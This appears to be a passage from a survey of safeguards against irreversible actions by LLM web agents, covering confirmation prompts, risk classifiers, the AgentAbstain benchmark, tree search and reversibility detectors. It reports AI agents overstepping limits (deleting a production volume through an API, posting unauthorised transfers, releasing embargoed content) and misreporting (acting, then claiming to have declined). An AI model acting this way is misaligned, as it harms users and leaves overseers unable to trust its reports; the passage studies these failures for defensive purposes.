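A reactive agent learns the result of an action too late, so many safeguards interrupt it just before it acts. The simplest is to ask the user for confirmation, which Railway's API did not do. Abdelwahab explains that automated scripts rely on the API to carry out valid requests immediately, and the agent's request looked just like a script's. People using Railway's dashboard already had 48 hours to reverse the same kind of deletion. According to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), the company has since extended that window to the API.

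Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete alone, such as approval by text message. An ordinary prompt in a command-line tool often fails this test because the tool has an option to skip the prompt. According to Railway's documentation, the command that deletes files from a volume has a "skip confirmation" option but will not run for an AI agent. That restriction applies to the command, but the PocketOS agent sent its request straight to the API.

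How well confirmation works also depends on what the user sees. If the agent had asked Crane for permission to delete a staging volume, he might well have agreed, because the request would have repeated the mistake in the agent's plan. A better prompt would use facts from the system that will execute the action, such as a warning that the volume holds production data.

A written instruction to the model is weaker than either. The rule that the agent quoted in its "confession" forbade destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them. Its wording arguably didn't cover deleting a volume through an API, though its purpose almost certainly did. Crane concludes that such instructions are only advice and that the service has to enforce the restrictions.

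An agent that asked the user to approve every click would be useless, and users would soon approve everything without reading it. One remedy is a classifier that estimates the risk of each action, so that the agent interrupts the user only when the risk is high. *WebGuard* (2025) provides data for training and testing such classifiers. Its human annotators sorted actions from 193 websites in 22 domains into three levels of risk. The lowest level, "safe", covers actions with trivial effects that the user can undo immediately and that don't matter outside the immediate context. Typing a review without submitting it is safe by this standard.

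Even a good classifier produces many false alarms when dangerous actions are rare. Suppose 20 of an agent's 1,000 actions are dangerous, and the classifier catches 95% of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. The user then gets 68 prompts, of which 49 are false alarms, and one dangerous action still goes through. If the page doesn't make clear what a "Reserve" button does, a classifier that uses only the page has no more information about it than the agent does. Some newer guards predict the result of the action first, which makes them a form of model-based planning.

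### Knowing when not to act

An agent can also decide on its own to hold back, either by declining or by asking a question. Liu and colleagues call this *abstention* and built the AgentAbstain benchmark to measure it. The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The tasks in each pair differ by one change to the instruction, the tools or the data. The agent should complete one task and abstain from the other, where the change introduces a problem such as a missing detail, contradictory instructions, a broken tool or conflicting records.

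An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that acts at random has an expected score of at most 25%. For tasks that change something, such as sending an email, the score depends on whether the agent executed the critical action and on another model's judgement of its final reply. When the task is only to provide information, the score depends on the reply alone.

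Liu and colleagues tested 17 models, which handled an average of 45.7% of pairs correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best at 59.5%, with Claude Opus 4.7 almost level at 59.4%. On average, the models did 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and abstained on 59.1% of those they should have left alone. They were no more cautious with tasks that would change something than with requests for information. When the reason to abstain came up during the task, in 74% of failures the agent had seen that reason in a tool's output and carried on anyway.

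The runs in which the agent should have abstained ended in four ways:

| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent held back and said so | 59.9% |
| The agent held back but did not say so | 17.8% |
| The agent went ahead | 19.7% |
| The agent acted, then claimed to have declined | 2.6% |

The last row covers 115 runs. Liu and colleagues consider this outcome the most dangerous because the user has reason to believe that nothing happened. On tasks that would change something, GPT-5.1 did this in 10.1% of the runs where it should have abstained, and GPT-5.2 did so in 8.6%. Both models posted unauthorised $500 transfers after acknowledging that the verification tool was missing. In another task, three models tried to send $5,000,000 and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

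These figures need some caution because a language model generated the tasks and environments, and each model attempted each task only once. Three people did check a sample of 100 pairs, and each of them rated at least 94% of the pairs well designed. Still, the results suggest that models don't automatically get better at abstaining as they get better at solving tasks. A model that completed the task in one half of a pair was, if anything, slightly less likely to abstain correctly in the other half. Newer Claude and Gemini models abstained more reliably than older ones, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively, so models can improve at this. Newer GPT-5 models got better at acting but worse at abstaining.

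### Whether reasoning already counts as simulation

A reactive agent may still predict the outcome of an action before taking it. A modern reasoning model can write pages of thoughts before it clicks, and some of them will be predictions, such as "this button probably opens a form". The language model would then be serving as its own world model.

The boundary between reactive agents and model-based planners is blurred, since a reactive agent can also predict the outcomes of its actions. But that prediction is optional, whereas a model-based planner predicts the outcome of every candidate action as a fixed step. Yao and colleagues made their agent write a thought before each action when it answered questions, but in longer tasks such as shopping they let the model decide when to think, so it could press "Buy" without writing a thought first.

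The predictions also have to be accurate. Chae and colleagues gave four models from 2024 a web page and an action, and asked which of two pages would come next. The wrong option was a similar-looking page from the same task. The models were right 54.75% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. In a second test, where models had to pick the best of ten actions, GPT-4o was right 53% of the time, and 73% when it could also see the page each action would lead to. GPT-4o could use information about outcomes but evidently didn't produce enough of it on its own.

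Those models are old, and current ones very likely predict better. AgentAbstain tested much newer models, though, and many of the failures it found did not involve prediction. For example, GPT-5.4 had a label in its context marking a document as confidential and embargoed, and read the label out, but then produced the protected content.

### The theorem that general agents contain world models

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) strengthens the objection by proving that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model, whether or not its designers gave it one.

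The theorem concerns goals made up of a sequence of subgoals, or of alternatives between such sequences. Suppose that for every goal with up to *n* subgoals in sequence, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. Let *P* be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Then anyone who knows the agent's policy can calculate an estimate *P̂* of that probability, with an error of at most

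|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

The estimate improves as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer goals.

The proof extracts the probabilities by offering the agent choices between two goals. As a simplified example, suppose a button opens a form on 70% of presses. The agent must choose between two goals for 100 presses, getting the form at most *k* times or getting it more than *k* times. A competent agent chooses "more than *k*" when *k* is low and "at most *k*" when *k* is high, and it switches near 70. The switching point therefore reveals the probability, even if the agent never states it.

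Richens and colleagues also tried a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. This version recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action can provably be optimal even though its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a world model in an agent that is reactive in this extreme sense. Most LLM agents pursue longer goals, so the theorem may be relevant to them, but it offers little reassurance about irreversible actions.

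One reason is that the theorem assumes an ergodic environment, where no mistake is permanent. It also assumes that the agent observes the full state, but web agents observe only part of it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the second assumption and extends the result to less general agents.

The theorem also allows the agent's world model to miss rare events. With *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1, the formula allows an error of about 0.015 for an outcome with a true probability of 0.01, so the model could give that outcome a probability of zero. If a button completes a purchase without warning once in a hundred times, the user would want the agent's model to include that outcome.

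Richens and colleagues say that they prove that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Their procedure extracts the model by querying the agent about many different goals, whereas an agent at work pursues one goal and produces one action at a time. Claude Opus 4.6 might have given a correct answer if asked what deleting a Railway volume does to the backups on it, but nothing in the loop made it consider that question before it sent the request. It also could not have known from general knowledge which database was on that volume, so it would have had to check.

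## Tree search that tries actions in the real environment

A reactive agent that clicks the wrong button has to continue from the resulting state, but an agent that uses tree search in the real environment can go back and try another button.

*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024) presents a version of tree search for web agents that Koh, McAleer and colleagues describe as the first to raise success rates on realistic websites. Later systems explore in a different order or use a different method to return to earlier states, but they all need some way to return.

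### Best-first search over web pages

The method is a *best-first search*, which always continues from the most promising state in its queue. It uses a language model for two jobs. One is to propose actions, as in a reactive agent. The other is to serve as the value function, which scores a state from 0 to 1:

*v*p = *f*v(*I*, {*o*1, …, *o*p}).

*I* is the user's instruction, and *o*1 to *o*p are the observations up to and including the page at state *s*p. Koh and colleagues show GPT-4o the screenshots, the actions so far and the page's address. They ask it whether the agent has completed the task (scored 1), is on the way to completing it (0.5) or has failed (0), then average the scores from 20 sampled answers.

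States that await a score wait in a queue called the *frontier*, ordered by priority. The search has a maximum depth *d*, a branching factor *b*, a budget *c* and a score threshold θ. For each decision, it runs as follows:

1. Take the state with the highest priority from the frontier. In the first round, this is the agent's current page.
2. Go to that state in the environment, backtracking if necessary.
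3. Score the state with the value function, and remember it if it is the best so far.
4. Stop if the score is at least θ or if the agent has now scored *c* states.
5. Otherwise, unless the state is already at the maximum depth, generate candidate actions. The language model produces 20 answers, and the *b* most frequent actions become the candidates.
6. Execute each candidate and add the resulting state to the frontier, using the score of the state it came from as its priority. Return to step 1.

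When the search stops, the agent goes to the best state it found and makes its next decision from there. Step 6 temporarily gives each new state another state's score because scoring each one immediately would require more backtracking.

Koh and colleagues used a depth of 5, a branching factor of 5 and a budget of 20. The agent stops after scoring the 20th state, before generating candidates from it, so it expands at most 19 states and executes at most 19 × 5 = 95 candidate actions per decision. The depth limit doesn't lower this figure at the start of a task, because a tree with five branches at every state has far more than 19 states to expand. If an implementation instead waits to execute each candidate until its state reaches the front of the queue, the agent tries at most 19 new actions. Neither figure includes the actions that the agent repeats to backtrack.

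### Going back by resetting and replaying

The browser's back button can lose the scroll position and any text the agent has typed, so Koh and colleagues store the sequence of actions that leads to each state. To return to a state, the agent resets the environment to its starting point and repeats the sequence. Returning to a state three actions deep therefore takes three more actions.

Tree search in the real environment works if the reset restores everything that matters and the same actions always lead to the same state. Koh and colleagues tested the method on self-hosted copies of websites and treated the transition function as deterministic. On a live shopping site, an agent can restart its own browser but can't reset the shop's records.

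Suppose a user wants a kettle that costs at most €40 and arrives by Friday. The user is logged in, and the shop has their card details. The search finds three candidates on the results page:

- Branch A clicks "Buy now" on the first kettle, which places an order immediately. The confirmation page gives a delivery date of next Tuesday.
- Branch B adds a second kettle to the basket. It costs €35 and arrives on Thursday.
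- Branch C opens the page of a third kettle, which costs €55.

The value function gives B the highest score, so the agent returns to B and checks out. This is the right choice, but the results differ between a sandbox (an isolated copy of the shop) and the live site. The table below assumes that the agent takes each branch's first action only once and that resetting the sandbox restores the shop's records.

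| Point in the search | Orders in the sandbox | Orders on the live site |
|---|---|---|
| After trying A | 1 | 1 |
| After backtracking and trying B | 0 | 1 |
| After backtracking and trying C | 0 | 1 |
| After returning to B and checking out | 1 | 2 |

The user pays for two kettles even though the search rejected the first one. A test that checks only whether the agent ordered a suitable kettle would count this as a success.

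The table also understates the risk from replays. In the published algorithm, the agent executes a candidate in step 6 and may have to execute it again in step 2, when it returns to score the resulting state. On the live site, branch A could therefore place two orders before the value function has scored either. Each replay of branch B adds another kettle to the basket, and the agent may then check out with all of them.

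Branches can also affect each other's results. If A and B were two ways to buy the same kettle, trying A might take the last one in stock. The search would then record B as a failure, although B would have worked if the agent had tried it first.

### What the agent gains from a real trial

Despite these risks, trying actions lets the agent observe outcomes instead of guessing them. In one example from Koh and colleagues, the agent had to find a classified ad containing a particular image. It failed when it always took the first action the language model produced, but succeeded when it could try the alternatives and look at the resulting pages. In the test by Chae and colleagues, GPT-4o also chose better when it could see each action's result.

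On VisualWebArena, a benchmark of 910 web tasks that involve images, search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4%. On WebArena, it raised the rate from 15.0% to 19.2%. People succeed at 89% of the tasks on VisualWebArena and 78% on WebArena. The search agent could commit to at most five actions per task on VisualWebArena, while the same agent without search reached 19.8% with up to 30, so longer action sequences don't explain the gain there.

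These results are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and some agents without search already had much higher success rates on WebArena, up to 45.7%. *ExACT* (2024), which uses a Monte Carlo method, soon beat the search agent on VisualWebArena by a relative 6% to 30%, depending on the website.

Observing an outcome helps only if the agent can judge it. On a subset of 200 VisualWebArena tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 24.5% of the time without search. Search with a single output from the value function raised this to 28.5%, and averaging 20 outputs raised it to 37.0%. The rate was 43.5% when Koh and colleagues replaced the value function with the benchmark's own success test, which an agent wouldn't have on a live website.

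With a search budget of 5 instead of 20, the success rate on the same subset was 32.0%, which is 60% of the gain achieved with the larger budget. By the calculation above, the smaller budget allows at most 20 candidate executions per decision instead of 95. For an agent on a live site, having fewer executions would probably justify the lower success rate, though 20 trials are still too many if one of them places an order.

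### Whether the value function can block a dangerous action

Koh and colleagues warn that a deployed agent must keep destructive actions out of its search. They use "destructive" more narrowly than Dihan and colleagues, for actions that irreversibly change a website, such as placing an order. They propose a classifier that predicts which actions are destructive, or handwritten rules that put certain pages off limits. They also argue that such constraints are easier to add with tree search because they can go directly into the value function.

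The published algorithm can't score an action before executing it, because the value function needs the observation *o*p, which the agent gets only by executing the action that leads to *s*p. If "Buy now" places an order, the value function can first detect the problem on the confirmation page, and by then a score of 0 can't prevent the order.

The agent expands every state it scores, however low the score, unless the search stops or has reached its maximum depth. Even if the value function gives a checkout page a score of 0, the agent executes five candidate actions there, and one of them may be "Place order". The low score only delays the agent's return to the resulting states.

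The suggestion would partly work if the agent skipped step 5 whenever a state's score fell below some limit. The agent would then leave a checkout page without clicking anything. This would protect the user from orders that require a recognisable final page, but not from one-click purchases on an ordinary results page. It would also stop the search from completing an order that the user wants, so the agent would need another way to place it, such as asking the user for approval after the search.

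To block a particular action, the agent has to check it between steps 5 and 6, using the current page and the proposed action. This calls for the classifier that Koh and colleagues propose rather than a function that scores states. WebOperator includes such a check. Koh and colleagues also mention searching inside a world model, or limiting the method to work such as programming and spreadsheets, where the agent can undo its actions.

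### Monte Carlo search and the assumption of a way back

*Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), which helped computers beat the best human players at Go, explores in a different order. It follows one path at a time, usually to the end of the task, and uses the result to update its estimates for every state on the path. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, adapted it to LLM agents under the name LATS. To choose a path, LATS picks the next state with the highest value of

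UCT(*s*) = *V*(*s*) + *w*√(ln *N*(*p*) / *N*(*s*)).

*V*(*s*) is the estimated value of state *s*, *N*(*s*) is the number of times the search has visited it, *N*(*p*) is the number of visits to the state before it, and *w* is a weight. The second term is a bonus for rarely visited states. With *w* = 1 and ten visits to the previous state, a state visited once gets a bonus of about 1.5, and one visited eight times gets about 0.5. If values lie between 0 and 1, the search nearly always chooses the less familiar state. The formula has no term for the harm that an unfamiliar action might do.

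LATS samples several actions at each state and executes them in the environment. Like Koh and colleagues' search, it scores each resulting state only after the agent has seen it. Zhou and colleagues consider this an advantage because the score then reflects real feedback. After a failed attempt, the language model writes a note on what went wrong, for use in later attempts.

In WebShop, the simulated shop from the ReAct experiments, an attempt ends when the agent clicks "Buy". The simulator then scores the purchase, and LATS can try again, with up to 30 attempts per task. With GPT-3.5, LATS succeeded on 38% of 50 tasks, compared with 28% for ReAct and 32% for the best of 30 ReAct attempts. In a real shop, 30 attempts could result in 30 orders, or more if the agent clicks "Buy" several times while exploring one path. The agent also wouldn't receive a score for how well each purchase matched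 the user's instructions.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that LATS requires the agent to return to earlier states, which not every environment allows. But they describe the requirement as "not a shortcoming but rather a feature", since agents can go back in many settings, including programming, web shopping and text games. They also point out that a language model can return to an earlier step if the earlier text is copied back into its input. But as Zhai and colleagues observed, this doesn't undo anything in the outside world. The agent can undo a purchase in WebShop because WebShop is a simulator, so this is little evidence that it could do the same on the live web.

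In *Agent Q*, Putta, Mills and colleagues (2024) ran MCTS on a live website, OpenTable, where their agent had to book restaurant tables. The task took 13.9 steps on average. They used MCTS to collect successful and failed attempts, and GPT-4V, a model that can read images, judged whether each attempt had succeeded. They then trained the agent's model, Llama 3 70B, to prefer the actions that had led to better results. After a day of data collection, its success rate rose from 18.6% to 81.7% without search, and to 95.4% when the trained agent could also search during the task.

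An attempt counted as successful only if the agent had clicked "complete reservation". One round of training used 600 successful attempts, all of which therefore ended with that click. On a live site, the click makes a real booking unless something intercepts it. A restaurant booking can usually be cancelled, but until it is, other guests can't have the table.

The 81.7% result shows that an agent can benefit from search during training and then follow a single path, like any other reactive agent, when it works for a user. The risky trials therefore take place during training, and a developer could run them in a sandbox if it resembles the live site closely enough for the training to carry over.

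Agent Q also judges actions earlier than LATS does. A second copy of the language model ranks the proposed actions by how useful they seem before the agent executes any of them. The ranking is based only on usefulness, but a safety check would fit well at this step.

Putta and colleagues are more cautious about reversibility than Zhou and colleagues. They say that an agent cannot always undo its actions on real websites and that MCTS may require many risky interactions there. Another search strategy may therefore suit live sites better. They worry most about emails, payments and filings, and suggest that agents may need additional safety critics and human involvement in training.

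### Clicking back and restoring saved files

*BEAP-Agent* (Lu, Weng et al., 2026) applies *depth-first search* to desktop software. The agent continues along one path until it gets stuck, then returns to the nearest earlier state with untried options. It can go back several steps at once, which is useful because Lu and colleagues found that an agent often detects a mistake only several steps after making it.

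BEAP-Agent returns to an earlier state by undoing its actions instead of resetting and replaying. A language model reads the record of past actions and generates ordinary clicks and keystrokes to reverse them, such as closing a window or deleting text. Another model then compares the screen with the earlier state, and the agent tries again if they don't match.

BEAP-Agent was tested on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks on real desktop software in virtual machines. It backtracked in 35.8% of tasks, taking 2.72 steps on average, and got back to a valid state 65.5% of the time (over 80% in Chrome). It completed 28.2% of all tasks, compared with 26.3% without backtracking. The difference is about seven tasks, small enough to be partly chance.

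A method that returns to the earlier state only about two times in three is not a reliable safeguard, even for actions that can be undone. The check also relies on screenshots, so if the agent sends a message and then closes the window, the screen may look the same as before and the agent may wrongly conclude that it has recovered.

*TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the program that runs the agent to return it to earlier states. At the end of each stretch of work, this program saves the agent's state as a node in a tree, with a short summary. The language model reads all the summaries, picks a node to resume and writes an instruction for what to do there. The program then restores that node exactly, so the model doesn't have to work out how to get back to it.

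In software engineering tasks, the program saves a snapshot of the code repository. For research questions over a fixed collection of documents, it doesn't need to save anything, because reading a document doesn't change it.

Li and colleagues compared TreeFlex with FoldAgent, which gives subtasks to temporary branches and keeps only a report from each. After training, TreeFlex solved 54.9% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, and FoldAgent solved 43.3%. The systems differ in their prompts and tools, and they trained each configuration only once, so the gap doesn't measure the value of backtracking alone. With training, the share of attempts in which TreeFlex backtracked to an earlier node fell from 43.0% to 12.2%, while its success rate rose from 51.1% to 54.9%.

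Of the systems described here, TreeFlex comes closest to real reversibility, but only because Li and colleagues chose tasks where the saved state includes everything that matters. A repository snapshot covers only the files in the repository. If the agent runs a test that sends an email or deletes a record from a remote database, restoring the snapshot brings back the code but doesn't recover the record or unsend the email.

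## Detecting actions that cannot be undone and postponing them

A search that executes every candidate action before evaluating it will sometimes make a purchase the user didn't want. An agent can avoid many such mistakes by judging whether each action is reversible before executing it. It explores the actions that seem safe first and postpones the others. After taking an irreversible action, the agent discards the branches it saved earlier, because the environment has changed, and continues from the new state.

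In the kettle example, the agent would look at all three kettles' pages before pressing any "Buy now" button. It would then place one order and not go back to try another branch. But if the agent mistakes "Buy now" for a harmless link, it may still press it early.

### How WebOperator orders its actions

WebOperator, the web agent built by Dihan and colleagues, adds this idea to best-first search. It sorts actions into four types:

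- *Safe* actions change only temporary state. They include scrolling, opening a dropdown list and going to another page.
- *Destructive* actions change persistent state, as submitting a form often does.
- *Terminating* actions end the search with an answer and leave the website as it is.
- *Invalid* actions would cause an error, such as clicking a disabled button.

On each page, GPT-4o proposes up to three actions, each in response to a different version of the prompt. WebOperator rejects invalid actions, merges duplicates and scores the rest before executing any of them:

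*v*t = *f*v(*I*, {(*o*1, *a*1), …, (*o*t, *a*t)}).

This score is a prediction, unlike the one in Koh and colleagues' search, because the last pair is the current page and the proposed action. A language model produces it by comparing the action with a checklist of subgoals for the task. The score measures progress, not safety, so "Place order" may score very well because the user wants to order something.

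WebOperator therefore needs a separate check for destructive actions. Unlike WebGuard's trained classifiers, this check is a short list of rules:

1. If the user has not logged in, no action counts as destructive.
2. A click counts as destructive only if it is on a button. Links and other elements count as safe.
3. A button counts as safe if it is disabled, opens a pop-up, or has a label such as "back", "search", "refresh" or "export".
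4. All other buttons count as potentially destructive, and so does pressing Enter after filling in a field.
5. Everything else counts as safe.

The rules are fast, but they have exceptions. A visitor can book a restaurant table or send a complaint without logging in. Some sites use a link for "Delete". WebOperator treats ticking a checkbox as safe, but many settings pages save the change immediately. Online editors save text without waiting for Enter.

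Proposed actions wait in a queue that holds four. The agent normally takes safe actions first. It delays terminating actions until it has found a set number of them, because stopping too early can also ruin a task. When the queue is too long, the agent keeps only the destructive action with the highest score, since executing one invalidates the others.

The published pseudocode contains an exception to this order. If the queue is over its limit or contains more than one destructive action, the agent takes the action at the front, unless that action would end the search too early. If the score alone determines which action is at the front, as it seems to, a destructive action can run while safe ones are still waiting. The two "Reserve" buttons in the hotel example would trigger this exception.

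### The check after execution

WebOperator checks again after executing an action, this time by looking at the HTTP requests that the browser sent to the website. Each request has a method. GET normally retrieves a page, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE normally send or change data. If the action caused only GET requests, WebOperator classifies it as safe. If it caused any of the others, WebOperator classifies it as destructive, marks all earlier states as invalid and makes the current state the new root of the search tree.

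Suppose the agent clicks "Reserve" and this books the non-refundable room. The agent detects the change from the POST request and correctly stops treating the old list of rates as a state in the search tree that it can return to. This may prevent a second booking, but it can't prevent the first, because the check runs only after the action has been executed.

The HTTP rule can also be wrong in both directions. By convention, GET requests should not change anything important, but a site's developers can ignore the convention. Some hypothetical examples:

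| Action | Request | Verdict | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a one-click "unsubscribe" link | GET | Safe | Removes the user from a mailing list |
| Clicking "delete" in an old administration page | GET | Safe | Deletes a record |
| Sending a chat message over an open WebSocket connection | No new HTTP request | Safe | Someone may read the message |
| Searching with a form that sends its filters by POST | POST | Destructive | Displays results |
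| Scrolling on a page that collects usage statistics | POST | Destructive | Adds an entry to the site's statistics |

If a safe action is mistaken for a destructive one, the agent loses its saved branches but the user is not harmed. Mistaking a destructive action for a safe one is worse because the agent keeps the old branches and may repeat the action when it backtracks.

One of WebOperator's precautions has a similar weakness. To check whether a web address is valid, the agent can load it in a spare tab, which shares the user's login. If the address is a one-click link that confirms a booking, the check will confirm the booking.

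### Trial backtracking in a parallel tab

WebOperator looks for a *checkpoint* near the target state, meaning a page that looks the same after a refresh and has a different address from the page before it. The agent goes straight to that address and repeats only the remaining steps, such as scrolling or filling in a field, whereas Koh and colleagues replay every action from the start.

WebOperator first repeats its earlier steps in a parallel browser tab. Before each step, it compares the page with a snapshot from its first visit. The snapshot records the page's structure, which lets the agent recognise a state but not restore it. Requiring an exact match would fail on many live pages because small details keep changing, so the agent finds the element that the next action needs, checks that its role, label, value and status are the same, and compares the surrounding part of the page. If anything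 differs, the agent closes the tab and chooses another action. If everything matches, it continues in the new tab and closes the old one.

Dihan and colleagues describe this as a reliable backup for cases where the rules miss a destructive action. It is reliable for temporary state, since a failed attempt leaves the original tab untouched. But both tabs use the same account on the same server, so a repeated step can still add another kettle to the basket. The comparison prevents this only if adding the first kettle visibly changed the part of the page the agent checks.

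On sites that change constantly, the comparison may fail every time. The agent can then never go back, and the search becomes a single path.

### What WebOperator's results measure

With GPT-4o, WebOperator completed 54.6% of the 812 tasks in WebArena when allowed 20 steps per task, 42.7% with 10 steps and 24.4% with 5. The best earlier tree-search agent using GPT-4o had completed 37.2%, but an agent without tree search had completed 53.0%.

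The agent backtracked at least once in about 40% of the successful tasks, and five or more times in fewer than 3%. Backtracking evidently helped, but the agent might have completed some of those tasks without it.

On a smaller set of 155 tasks, Dihan and colleagues added the parts of the system one after another. The percentages they report correspond to these numbers of completed tasks:

| Version | Tasks completed |
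|---|---|
| Basic reactive agent | 74 |
| With better and more varied candidate actions | 85 |
| With ordinary tree search | 80 |
| With handling of destructive actions and checkpoints | 80 |
| With the new order for selecting actions | 91 |
| With trial backtracking in a parallel tab | 93 |

Ordinary tree search made the agent slightly worse, and handling destructive actions did not change the total number of completed tasks. Most of the later gain came with the new selection order, which postpones both destructive and terminating actions, so the table does not show how much each kind of postponement contributed. The table also gives little information about safety, because an agent could make far fewer unwanted purchases and still complete the same number of tasks.

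The HTTP check confirmed only about 37% of the actions that the first check had flagged, and the rest were false alarms. This 37% is the detector's *precision*, and it is the figure most directly relevant to safety.

Precision doesn't measure how many destructive actions the detector missed. Suppose it flags 100 actions and 37 of them are destructive. Its precision is 37% whether it missed 4 other destructive actions or 37, but it caught about 90% of the destructive actions in the first case (37 of 41) and only half in the second. The confirmations also come from the HTTP rule, so they include that rule's errors.

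False alarms matter less for WebOperator than for a system that asks the user about every flagged action, because WebOperator only tries something else first. Dihan and colleagues suggest that a world model could make the first check more precise, though this would take more computation.

WebOperator completed 63.6% of 129 tasks on real websites, compared with 48.8% for AgentOccam, an agent without tree search. Only three of those tasks were on Amazon or Booking, so this is weak evidence about how well the detector would work on real purchases.

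### Stopping when a reset is likely to fail

Reinforcement learning researchers have trained detectors from experience instead of writing rules. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains two policies for a robot at the same time. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy tries to return the robot and its surroundings to a starting state.

While learning to reset, the second policy also learns a function *Q*reset(*s*, *a*), which estimates how well a reset would go if the robot took action *a* in state *s*. If a successful reset earns a reward of 1 and a failed one earns 0, this is the probability of getting back. Before the robot executes an action from the forward policy, the program checks whether

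*Q*reset(*s*, *a*) < *Q*min.

Leave No Trace blocks an action if a learned estimate indicates that the reset policy is unlikely to return the robot to its starting state afterward. The reset policy then takes over, which Eysenbach and colleagues call an *early abort*. As the reset policy improves, more actions pass the test and the robot can explore further. Moldovan and Abbeel's rover also had to be able to get home, but it needed a map and a belief about the terrain. Leave No Trace needs neither, though its learned estimate doesn't guarantee that the robot can return.

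The estimate can be badly wrong in unfamiliar states. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore usually trained 20 versions of *Q*reset and blocked an action if any of them fell below the threshold. When they used only one version, a robot arm failed to learn a puck-pushing task and still needed many *hard resets*, in which someone has to restore the environment. Too much caution can also prevent learning. In a small grid world, the strictest rule stopped the agent from exploring when the threshold was high.

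Early aborts reduced hard resets in all three of these tasks:

- In the grid world, some squares are traps. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced hard resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task.
- In the puck task, the arm can knock the puck out of reach. The robot learned somewhat more slowly than one that received a hard reset after every attempt, but it reached the same reward with half as many hard resets.
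- In a task where a simulated "cheetah" learns to run on a cliff, it can fall off the edge. It needed about a tenth as many hard resets and ended with a much higher reward, probably because it wasted less time at the bottom.

All the experiments took place in simulation, where a fall does no damage. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the robot can learn to avoid a dangerous state only after it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a hard reset. An agent that learned this way on live booking sites would have to make some bookings it couldn't cancel. The method also treats all hard resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach.

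The method also assumes that the robot can complete its task in a state from which it can still reset, so it would be a poor fit for a user who wants the non-refundable room.

On the web, it is hard even to tell whether a reset has succeeded. Eysenbach and colleagues remark that if we cannot tell the state after a reset from the starting state, the robot has left no trace. This test fails in the hotel example because the list of rates looks the same before and after the booking.

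### Inferring irreversibility from the order of events

A detector can also learn from the order of events. If the order is easy to predict, the change is probably irreversible. *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) gives the example of a glass that falls from a table and shatters. The intact glass always comes before the broken one. A rubber ball bounces back up, so someone who saw one picture of it at table height and another of it on the floor could not tell which came first.

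Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, turn this into a measure. Let ψ(*x*, *y*) be the probability that *y* comes after *x*, given that both occur in the same run. If action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s*′, its estimated reversibility is

φ̄π(*s*, *a*) = E[ψ(*s*′, *s*)],

the average probability that *s* comes after *s*′. This is 0 for the falling glass and about 0.5 for the ball.

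This estimate is provably at least half of φπ(*s*, *a*), the probability that an agent following policy π returns to *s*. An estimate of 0.05 therefore means that the agent returns at most 10% of the time. But an agent following a different policy might return more often, and for safety the important question is whether any policy would let it return.

A second result partly answers this question. If π takes every available action with a probability above ρ in every state, and some policy is sure to undo the action within *K* steps, the estimate must be at least ρ^*K*/2. An estimate below that value therefore means that no policy is sure to undo the action within *K* steps. But the value quickly becomes too small to be useful as *K* grows. In Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes around a warehouse, one push can take 17 moves to undo. With four equally likely moves, ρ^17/2 is about 3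 in 100 billion. In practice, researchers have to choose the threshold by experiment.

A neural network learns without labels to predict which of two observations from the same run came first. The observations are not too far apart in time, and the network receives them in random order. Grinsztajn and colleagues use its predictions in two ways. Reversibility-aware exploration (RAE) subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward when a change seems irreversible. Reversibility-aware control (RAC) checks each action before the agent takes it, rejects it if it seems irreversible, and samples again until it finds one that seems reversible enough.

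| Task | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart, with no reward for the task | RAE | The agent learned to reach the maximum of 200 steps |
| Balancing the pole for up to 50,000 steps | RAC | An agent that acted at random reached the maximum, while two standard agents reached at most 2,801 |
| Crossing a lawn without stepping on the grass | RAC | The agent never spoiled any grass while learning the task, though it learned more slowly |
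| Solving 1,000 Sokoban levels | RAE | The agent solved virtually all of them |

The lawn result leaves out the damage done while collecting the detector's training data. Grinsztajn and colleagues trained the detector beforehand on runs by an agent that moved at random and presumably walked on plenty of grass. With both this method and Leave No Trace, an agent has to make mistakes before the method can help prevent them.

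Banning irreversible actions is often too strict. In Sokoban, only about 1% of actions are irreversible, but Ferret estimates that about half the levels require at least one, for example because a box belongs next to a wall. If RAC worked perfectly, it would make those levels impossible to solve. RAE still lets the agent make the push when the reward is worth the penalty.

The order of events also depends on the agent's habits. If an agent always reads the news before checking the weather, the detector may predict that the agent can't go back to the news afterwards. Grinsztajn and colleagues reduce this problem by training on agents whose behaviour changes over time and stays partly random.

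For web agents, the opposite error, mistaking an irreversible action for a reversible one, is more worrying. An agent that books a room and presses "back" sees the list of rates both before and after the confirmation page. A detector that compares only what is on the screen would treat the booking as reversible, like the bouncing ball.

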